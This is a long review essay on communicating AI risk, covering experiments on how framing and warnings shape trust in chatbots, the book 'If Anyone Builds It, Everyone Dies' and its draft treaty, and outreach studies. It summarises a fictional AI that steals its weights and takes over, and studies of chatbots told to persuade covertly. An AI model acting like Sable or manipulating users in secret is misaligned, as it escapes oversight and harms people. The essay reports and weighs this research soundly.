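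Others object to giving extinction priority, whatever its probability. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper argued in 2023 that talk of hypothetical future minds distracts people from the harm that companies are already doing with AI. This objection could be right even if the risk of extinction is real, because attention and money are limited, but even a small chance of extinction may be enough to justify explainer sites like these.

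AISafety.info's team can reply that it never claimed to cover everything and that its policy acknowledges the importance of smaller risks. This would be a complete answer if the site had a narrower name. But Doreen might reasonably visit a site called AISafety.info to find out whether it's safe to paste her customers' bank details into a chatbot, which isn't a question the site is meant to answer.

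Case uses "AI Safety" as a catch-all and spends less time on extinction. Case writes in the introduction that it is very hard to convince people, especially policymakers, of something that has never happened before. The introduction therefore concentrates on larger versions of existing dangers, such as terrorists who design viruses with AI's help, or governments that use it to hunt down protesters. Case adds that an advanced AI with the wrong goal could do such things by itself. This gives readers something to take seriously even if they reject the argument about extinction, but some will finish the introduction worried about terrorists and tyrants without having thought much about whether an AI could have goals of its own.

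Ng wrote that he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, so he planned to talk to people who took the risk seriously and report what he learned. AISafety.info's team could show the same openness by asking him to write its paragraph on dissenting experts.

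## Two experiments with short messages about language models

Cheng and colleagues' survey couldn't establish whether the metaphors people use for AI affect how much they trust it. Two research teams have since run experiments that can test this kind of question. One team showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The other warned people that chatbots can be instructed to persuade, just before they talked to a chatbot with such instructions.

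### Why a control group matters

The obvious way to test an explainer is to ask readers the same questions before and after they read it. But their answers can change for other reasons. They may think harder the second time, or guess what the researcher hopes to hear. People who give an extreme answer once also tend to give a milder one next time, because the first answer was partly chance. A before-and-after survey therefore measures a sum:

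change in readers = effect of the explainer + effect of everything else

A control group answers the same questions without the explainer. Its change estimates the second term, and subtracting it leaves the first.

The subtraction works only if the two groups start out alike. People who choose to read an explainer about AI are probably more interested in it than people who don't. Researchers therefore assign people to the groups at random, in effect tossing a coin for each one. With enough people, the groups will be roughly alike in age, politics and mood, and in things nobody thought to measure.

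### Machines, tools and companions

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos, each under five minutes long. All three have the same narrator, similar graphics and a section on how language models learn from huge amounts of text. The rest of their content is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can explain a complicated thing by its physical workings, by its purpose, or by treating it as if it had intentions.

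The machine video explains next-word prediction with the unfinished sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", which a model might continue with "beach" or "mountains". The tool video covers uses and tips, such as asking for the top tourist attractions in Paris instead of just about Paris. In the companion video, the narrator compares talking to a language model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". The model appears as a labelled box in the first two videos and as a robot in the third.

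In November 2024, the team recruited 470 American adults through Prolific and randomly assigned them to watch one of the videos or none. They excluded anyone who had studied or worked in computer science or who claimed more than basic knowledge of AI.

Everyone then rated how capable language models are of 40 things that minds do, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired. The scale ran from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The team used a statistical method to group capacities that people tended to rate alike, and informally called the three resulting groups cognitive, emotional and physiological. The emotional group also included free will and self-awareness.

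| Average rating out of 7 | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the ratings only slightly. The overall difference of 0.36 points is 6% of the scale's range. Even after hearing that a language model is like a caring friend, most viewers rated its emotional capacities low.

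The difference remained when the team excluded the five capacities that the companion video mentioned, so viewers apparently drew some conclusions of their own. However, the instructions asked viewers to answer from experience and from "what you just learned in the video", so viewers who didn't believe the video might still have based their answers on it.

Taken together, the three videos did not clearly raise or lower people's ratings, but they made people more confident in them. Viewers rated their confidence at 4.95 out of 7, compared with 4.47 for people who saw no video. The videos gave very different accounts of what a language model is, so greater confidence can't always have meant greater accuracy. The rise in confidence resembles the easiness effect of simplified texts.

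The extra confidence may not have come from information about AI. The control group watched nothing, so viewers may have felt better informed merely because they had watched something and written down what they learned. A control group that watched a five-minute video on an unrelated subject, such as bridges, would have settled this. The comparison between the companion video and the other two doesn't have this problem, since all three groups watched a video.

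People who watched the tool video trusted the output of language models more than people who watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31), with the other two groups in between. The experiment therefore does not support calling a chatbot a tool to lower trust. The tool video also gave practical tips, which may have raised trust more than the word "tool" did.

The tool and machine videos both made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.39 and 5.15, against 4.70 without a video). People who watched the machine video also felt more positive about language models than people who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48). This is some evidence against Tully and colleagues' conjecture that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal. But it comes from one question about general feelings, and Tully's team was mainly interested in whether people want to use AI.

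### Whether the videos changed what people relied on

Chen and colleagues ran a second study in August 2025, with 604 new participants who used chatbots at most once or twice a week. They measured ten of the capacities again, and the companion video raised the ratings by about as much as before.

Ratings of cognitive capacities had fallen from 5.58 to 5.22 since the first study, although language models had improved. The drop may reflect differences between the two samples rather than a change in how impressed people were. The team had not randomly assigned participants to the 2024 or 2025 study, and it had switched from screening them by what they said they knew about AI to screening them by how often they used it.

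The participants also answered eight factual questions with the help of an invented language model called Theta. For each question they saw an answer of about 100 words that the team had prepared with GPT-4o. Half the answers were wrong, and half, including both right and wrong ones, contradicted themselves. One answer stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, then that the government had completely banned diving there, and then that several licensed companies offered dives.

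The team counted a person as relying on Theta if her final answer matched Theta's. This happened 74% to 77% of the time across the four groups. The companion video didn't noticeably change how often people accepted a language model's answer, though it may have changed what they believed about language models.

The machine video made people less likely to go along with Theta's answers when those answers contradicted themselves. People who had watched it went along with 57% of the self-contradictory answers and 87% of the consistent ones, compared with 62% and 85% across all four groups. They may have been quicker to notice contradictions because they had just learned that a model picks each word by probability.

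Noticing contradictions didn't help people get the answers right in this test, because half of the self-contradictory answers were correct. Averaged over all four groups, people got about 45% of the questions right, slightly worse than tossing a coin, whether Theta's answer was consistent or not. They agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), probably because many of the correct answers are surprising. In ordinary use, a contradiction is probably a better sign of a mistake than it was in this test.

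Some people used Theta before they rated the ten capacities, and others used it afterwards. Among those who had watched the companion video, the people who used Theta first gave lower cognitive ratings (5.41 against 5.83). Seeing a chatbot contradict itself may be a good way to counter an exaggerated description of it. There was a similar drop among those who had watched the tool video, but no clear drop across all four groups combined, so this result needs repeating.

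### Wording matters less than content

Other experiments suggest that human-like wording has little effect by itself. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Participants read either that nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

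The researchers asked people before and after about topics such as responsibility for harm, loss of control and the replacement of workers. The wording made no substantial difference. A fifth group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their views changed substantially. The analysis included only the 815 people who passed a reading test, so careless reading is unlikely to explain why the wording mattered so little.

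Inie and Druga (2024) had found something similar in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. Overall, their 954 participants were no more likely to trust fictional products when the descriptions made the products sound human.

These results don't directly contradict Chen's, because the companion video changed the content as well as the wording. Its narrator claimed that language models show empathy and called them "social and intelligent beings". Hou and colleagues tried to keep the content the same, and they asked about AI's effects rather than its mental capacities. It seems that telling people a chatbot cares about them can change what they believe about chatbots, while writing "the model thinks" in a neutral article may have little effect. Hou and colleagues don't rule out an effect from years of exposure to such phrases.

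In an experiment reported in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) gave people a description of an AI companion as either having or lacking a mind, then let them talk to it. Describing it as having a mind made people somewhat less sceptical about feeling connected to it, but no less sceptical that it could help them grow as people.

A description of a model's abilities can still affect how people rate the model after they have used it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 people to use one of six models. Each person first saw a web page about a model, which was sometimes better or worse than the one they then used. Some people, for example, read about GPT-5 but used GPT-3.5. Before using the model, people whose model had been oversold rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and people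 whose model had been undersold rated theirs at 4.79. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close. The quality of participants' work depended on the model they used, not on the description.

A writer choosing between machine, tool and companion should probably start with accuracy. The claim that a chatbot truly cares about its users would be a poor choice for an explainer even if it affected no one. The choice between the other two depends on what readers need. The machine video would suit Doreen better because it would correct her belief about stored answers, though neither video would warn her about the bank details. Someone who has never got a useful reply might gain more from the tool video's tips about Paris.

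### A warning before a political conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a message of a few sentences. It told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be "'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and may emphasise one side of an issue. The message teaches one useful fact about deployed systems, that whoever sets up a chatbot can tell it to argue for something, but it doesn't explain how a model works.

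In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 Americans talked to Grok 4.5 about one of fifteen political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage. Participants in both studies gave their views before and after at least three exchanges with the chatbot. Those in the first study also chose which of two campaign groups should receive $100.

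The chatbot argued against each person's starting position. If someone started between 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, the researchers picked the chatbot's side at random. They also chose at random who saw the warning. Some people in the second study saw a longer version that also disclosed which side the chatbot would take.

Across both studies, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval: 36.8% to 59.5%). The longer version worked no better than the general one. This is encouraging for explainer writers, who can't know a particular chatbot's instructions.

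### How much is 48%?

People who saw no warning moved an average of 8.42 points towards the chatbot's position. Taking 48.1% off that gives

8.42 × 0.481 = 4.05

8.42 − 4.05 = 4.37

So someone who starts at 70 and hears arguments against her view would end up at about 62 without the warning and 66 with it. A researcher who surveyed only the people who saw the warning would find that they moved about four points towards the chatbot's side, and might conclude that the warning had failed. The researcher would need the control group to see that they would have moved about eight points without the warning.

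However, when Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points instead of percentages, they got only 2.06. The general warning removed 1.81 points in the first study and 3.23 in the second. The first result is much more precise, so it deserves about nine times the weight:

(9 × 1.81 + 1 × 3.23) / 10 = 1.95

This rough calculation comes close to 2.06. The average shift of 8.42 depends less on the first study but is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.50 to 16.34. A fair summary is that the warning roughly halved the shift, which amounted to between two and four points out of 100.

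The 8.42 points aren't all persuasion, either. Extreme answers tend to become milder, and because the chatbot argued against people's starting positions, this drift would look like persuasion. It should affect people with and without the warning equally, so subtracting one group's change from the other's removes it, but it still affects the percentage. If 2 of the 8.42 points were drift, for example, the warning would have removed 4.05 of the remaining 6.42 points, or 63%.

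Uneven dropout can also make randomly assigned groups less comparable. In the second study, 7.9% of the control group failed to finish, compared with 10.3% of those who saw the general warning and 11.6% of those who saw the longer one. If people left because they disliked the warning, those who remained would no longer match the control group. But the differences in dropout were not statistically significant, and excluding the group that saw the longer warning reduced the overall result only from 48.1% to 45.9%.

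The warning did not significantly lower trust in generative AI in general. Trust fell by an estimated 0.83 points out of 100, and the data are compatible with a change ranging from a fall of 2.35 points to a rise of 0.69. The warning may therefore have caused a small loss of trust, but not a large one.

### A British test with a similar result

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports almost the same percentage from an independent experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Only the message beside the chatbot differed between participants.

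| Message | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's instructions to persuade and to hide that aim | 6.3 |

The full disclosure cut the shift in half, but the label alone had no detectable effect. Of the people who saw the label, 98% remembered it. However, nearly everyone who saw no label also knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave people almost no new information. An explainer can fail in the same way if it corrects a mistake that few of its readers make, such as believing that a human writes a chatbot's replies.

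The disclosure also made people find the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and favour stronger penalties for it. That may be fair when a campaign hides its aims. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments may also want to use chatbots to inform the public, and an honest disclosure could make people judge them more harshly too.

The researchers chose issues on which an earlier experiment had produced large shifts, so 12.6 points isn't typical. The disclosure also described the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Orchinik and Rand's general warning gave none of these details, yet it produced a similar percentage reduction.

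### Does a warning also weaken good advice?

Neither persuasion experiment shows whether the warnings made people more discerning or just harder to persuade, because both measured how much people changed their views, not whether those views became more accurate. On the death penalty, there may be no agreed answer to judge accuracy against. But Orchinik and Rand also mention research in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories. A warning that halved that effect too would leave more people believing the theories, but they did not test this.

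*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes a small Estonian study in which 36 school students were given eight maths puzzles with answers from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. Beforehand, 19 of the students read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a short general introduction.

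Students who read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. On average, they made the right choice about whether to use ChatGPT's answer on 4.6 of the eight puzzles, compared with 5.0 for the control group. With so few students, the sizes of these effects are very uncertain.

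TRR 318, a German research centre, reports a similar problem in experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. Participants sorted images with advice from an AI that became less reliable. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

A warning may work better if it tells people when to be careful. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* reports an Australian trial in which adults without a university education saw a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, a set of images on the same subject or, in the control group, neither. They then rated, out of 5, how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions. For riskier questions, which would normally need a clinician's judgement, the average rating was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control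 group. The groups did not differ on less risky questions.

This is the pattern a writer would hope for, although trust in ChatGPT's answers also fell, and people reported only what they intended to do. A writer could similarly tell Doreen that a chatbot is fine for drafting a letter but that she should check the VAT threshold on the government's website. A general warning not to trust chatbots might put her off using one for either task.

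### Outside the experiment

Both main teams recruited people from paid online panels. In Chen's first study, about 94% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Random assignment makes the groups comparable with each other but not representative of the public. The participants also had to stay on each page until the video finished, while an ordinary viewer can leave at any time.

Persuasive conversations may also be rare in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave some people a chatbot that quietly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, those people's views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation in a survey moved views by 0.36, about ten times as much. Halving the smaller effect would make very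 little difference to any one person.

A change in people's attitudes may also be a poor guide to their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and those that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. So a warning that halves the shift in opinion won't necessarily halve the number of people who sign a petition.

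The biggest gap for explainer writers is that neither team tested whether people would still remember the message months later. Orchinik and Rand warned people just before the conversation and measured their views straight after it, but someone who reads the same sentences in an explainer may not meet a persuasive chatbot for months. A reminder in the chat window would solve this, but a company or campaign that wants its chatbot to persuade people has little reason to put one there. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that even if the law required a reminder, its effect might fade as people got used to it.

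## A book and public campaigns that argue for a position

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI. It openly argues for the conclusion stated in its title. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. They wrote the book for people who have never followed the debate about AI risk, and it soon reached the New York Times bestseller list.

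### The argument

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, explains the book's argument carefully before criticising it. The argument begins with the fact that developers can't read a model's weights to find out what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares call AI systems "grown, not crafted". They compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can't tell from its DNA how it will behave. The rest of the argument has four steps:

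1. Companies are trying to build a superintelligence, an AI better than every human at almost every mental task, and no law of physics stands in their way.
2. Training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, in the sense that a chess engine wants to win. The engine needs no feelings for this. Protecting the queen helps it win, so a successful engine protects its queen.
3. Developers won't get the wants they intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, but their descendants crave ice cream and Doritos.
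4. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people and would defeat them as easily as a modern army would defeat a cavalry regiment from 1825.

AISafety.info uses its orange-peeling robot to make a similar case, but it doesn't tell governments what to do about it.

Three chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI that steals a copy of its own weights, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. At the start, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, which Kraus called arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, so that part of the story no longer sounds like science fiction. The rest of the story doesn't follow from this, because an AI can be brilliant at mathematics without wanting to take over the world.

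Kraus thinks the case depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what people would do before anyone built one. Kraus argues that engineers can stop AI training halfway, run tests and make changes, which nobody could do with evolution. Even a very clever AI might fail to steal its weights from a company with good security. In the book's scenario, Sable's makers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects that an AI started a plague that lasts for years.

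Much of the disagreement is about whether developers can learn enough from weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think that methods tested on an AI too weak to kill everyone may fail on one that can, just as a spacecraft tested only on Earth may fail near Mars. Kraus replies that they never make clear why the change should be so sudden. If AI improves gradually, developers could use each generation to help make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. This is plausible for a system that solves the whole problem alone, but less so for one that helps people with parts of it.

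The title is broader than the argument, which applies only to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". Arc Magazine points out that Yudkowsky and Soares think a benevolent superintelligence might be feasible one day. Like several of Bjarnason's card headings, the title is memorable partly because it leaves out a condition.

### The demand

According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to monitor any cluster of more than eight of 2024's best AI chips. They also want to ban publishing research into more powerful AI techniques, and to back the rules with the threat of bombing data centres.

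The book's website gives the details in If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed without oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed if reported in advance, but a new international agency can monitor, refuse or pause it |
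| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, unless two-thirds of the agency's council approves an exception |

The limit for further training of an existing model is stricter, at 10²³. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 20 times the main limit, so the treaty would stop companies from training another model that large.

The agency would also monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the largest unmonitored cluster would reach the banned amount in

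10²⁴ / (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

That is two years at full speed, and it would take longer in practice. The same cluster would reach the reporting threshold in about a week. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says the thresholds are meant to exclude most household and personal use.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in the draft that they aren't policymakers and that the numbers are guesses. In a footnote, they accept that governments might prefer smaller steps at first. They advise against this, but MIRI is working on proposals for such steps anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares are much less tentative about the danger. Arc Magazine reports that Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and Soares above 95%.

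Transformer's reviewer accepts that people with these beliefs would want drastic measures, but complains that the book doesn't explain why governments should choose the ones it proposes over others. The reviewer also thinks the talk of bombing was a mistake, because the threat of force lies behind all international agreements and the authors could have made that point in a less shocking way.

### Parables and reviews

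Each chapter opens with a parable, and much of the argument relies on analogies. In one analogy, AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. The analogy quickly explains why companies might keep climbing even if they were afraid, but it assumes that one of the rungs is deadly, which Kraus and other critics dispute.

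Reviewers disagreed about whether the book was easy to read. David Shariatmadari of the Guardian called it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow", and Tom Whipple of the Times compared it to a thriller. Transformer's reviewer, who shares many of the authors' worries, found the prose "unbearably smug" and wondered why it spent five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl without properly explaining chains of thought. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual.

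In *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but less coherent. She also said she couldn't guess whether newcomers would find it convincing. Most reviewers of such a book are in the same position, since they read for a living and many already know the debate.

Transformer's reviewer asked why a superintelligence would wipe people out when people haven't wiped out monkeys. A reader replied that human activity endangers more than half of primate species, mostly as a side effect of clearing land for timber and farms. This is a good answer to anyone who finds the comparison reassuring, but it doesn't show that "everyone dies", because monkeys have survived.

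Some hostile reviews focus on Yudkowsky himself. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* recalls that he once expected his own team to build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010", which is relevant to how far readers should trust his forecasts. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* mentions that his Harry Potter fan fiction inspired an executive in Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, which is irrelevant. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sets a better standard by holding that all that matters is whether the book's central claim is correct.

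Opponents don't always describe the book fairly. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) says the book predicts disaster within the next decade, although Kraus notes that Yudkowsky and Soares are uncertain about timing. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* says they want all AI research to stop immediately, but their draft treaty would allow small training runs and make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars. Yudkowsky and Soares are partly to blame for this kind of misreading, since they chose the blunt title and wrote about air strikes.

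Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise a more serious objection in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that no evidence could count against the story. They have an interest in the answer, because they run Mechanize, an AI company whose work critics say will destroy the world. But they have a point, because if the final prediction came true, nobody would survive to report it. Researchers can test some of the earlier steps, such as whether training gives AI systems goals that nobody intended. Transformer's reviewer thought the growing evidence on such questions supported many of the book's concerns, and criticised the book for using so little of it.

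### The audience at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares gave a public talk about the book at Harvard University. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and others. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's answers to the same questions before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both sets of answers for 89 of them.

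The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Only the last row of the table includes the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
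|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

The people who knew least changed their views most. The fall among experts is much weaker evidence because it comes from only two people. Everyone also rated their own familiarity, and only after the event, so someone impressed by Soares might have decided that she had known less than she thought. This would exaggerate the pattern.

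The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The difference comes from the wide ranges. Nobody answered "50%" or "70%". People ticked "40–60%" or "60–80%", and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range. The median is the answer of the person in the middle, the 45th of 89, so in this part of the scale it has to stay where it is or jump by 20 points. The same thing can happen with five people:

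before: 30, 30, 50, 70, 70 (median 50, mean 50)

after: 30, 30, 70, 70, 70 (median 70, mean 54)

Only the third person chose a different range, and she may have moved only from 59% to 61%. At Harvard, 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. The mean is a better measure of how much the audience changed, but calculating it requires treating every answer as the middle of its range.

People's average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 out of 5, and the share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. The increase was largest (0.80) among those who had heard only a little before. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign of greater clarity. But Chen's videos also raised viewers' confidence, although they gave very different accounts of language models. Experts disagree widely on this question, so an hour with one speaker gives a newcomer little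 reason to feel surer about it.

The audience was not typical. Its average estimate was 50.5% before Soares spoke, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The researchers' question didn't ask them to assume that companies would go ahead unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. In earlier surveys, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed.

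Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from Soares's arguments and how much from spending an hour thinking about extinction alongside worried people. The tendency of extreme answers to drift towards the middle probably doesn't explain the change, since the average started in the middle. Social pressure might explain it, even though the answers were anonymous. The organisers could have created a control group by holding the talk on two evenings, assigning people to one at random, and surveying the second group before they heard it.

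Soares wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and the other author moderated the event, so both had reason to hope that the evening had made a difference. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the paper discusses self-selection and social pressure, though not the missing control group. But someone else should repeat the study, preferably with a sceptic as the speaker at some of the events.

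### A hundred readers and a hundred experts

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports a much bigger effect from much less effort. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about the dangers of AI. They spent an average of three minutes on the whole task. 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said it had made them more supportive of regulation.

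Wilson asked people after they read the text whether it had affected their concern, but he did not measure their concern beforehand. He offered three answers for more concern (slightly, moderately and much), one for no change and one for less, so readers who wanted to be polite could tell which kind of answer to choose. Twenty of the 100 readers were friends and relatives, whom he thanks for putting up with him "talking their ears off about AI risks for months". He recruited the other 80 through Prolific for $125.71.

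A story about people gradually losing control of AI raised concern most, by 1.88 on a scale where 3 meant "much more concerned". An explanation of why AI systems might take their goals too literally raised it least, by 1.24. Wilson acknowledges that the differences between the texts could easily be due to chance (p = .179). The study confirms only that most people will say a text influenced them when asked, though Wilson says it confirms that public opinion on AI risk is "highly tractable", meaning easy to influence.

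He openly aims to build a mass movement to slow AI down, which makes accuracy in the texts more important. One of them says that surveys generally find more concern about catastrophic risk among people who know more about AI. But Loakman and Lin's practitioners were less pessimistic about AI than the public, and at Harvard people's familiarity had no significant relationship with their estimates before the talk.

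Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a stronger design with 111 AI experts, most of them academics. They rated nine statements before and after reading one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings raised it no more than the article did.

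Only 87 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so Field could have missed a modest effect. Many of them also had little room to become more concerned, because 77% had already agreed that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field noticed that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Only 21% knew much about instrumental convergence, which AISafety.info illustrates with its orange-peeling robot. He suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, an explanation that applies the deficit model to scientists. But worry may instead lead to familiarity, since people who are already afraid of AI have more reason to read about it. Some of his sceptics had also read the passage and found it weak, and one complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

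The three studies fit the idea that newcomers are easier to persuade than experts, but they also fit the idea that looser methods produce bigger effects. In the main round of AI Impacts' survey, people gave a probability before and after a single argument, and only slightly more of them raised it than lowered it. That result is probably a better guide than Wilson's 79% to the effect of a short text.

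### Whether extinction distracts from other harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested critics' complaint that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some people saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that they differed more in content than in tone.

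The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

The results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .051). In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily be due to chance. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically"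 come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

These results are good evidence against the idea that a few headlines about extinction make people forget about bias. But the main questions let people rate every danger highly at once, and many critics are worried about limited resources, such as space on a newspaper's front page or a minister's time. A study using five headlines can't show how those resources are divided over several years.

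Some campaigners have concluded that warning about extinction is a poor way to win people over. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that messages about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern more. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI. Their advice fits what Hoes and Gilardi found people care about, but a campaigner who mainly fears extinction and talks only about jobs, because that message tests better, is hiding the reason for the campaign.

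### Campaigns to pause, to speed up and to deflate

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and it has strong public support. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports that hundreds marched through London with Pause AI UK in November 2026. One of them, a 33-year-old called Chris, admitted his fears sounded like science fiction but said many experts shared them.

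The American campaign is broader. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* invited people to walk out on 20 October 2026 and named 18 partner groups, including Stop the AI Race, National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, which campaigns on climate change. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), the protesters wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress. A coalition this broad can draw more protesters than one focused only on extinction, but it is harder to know what its supporters have agreed to, since a nurse may want protection for her job while another supporter wants a treaty.

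Campaigners for fast development have much more money. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs that want to block state AI laws and punish the politicians who promote them. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. The biggest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. A rival network, Public First, supports regulation. The AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm in February 2026.

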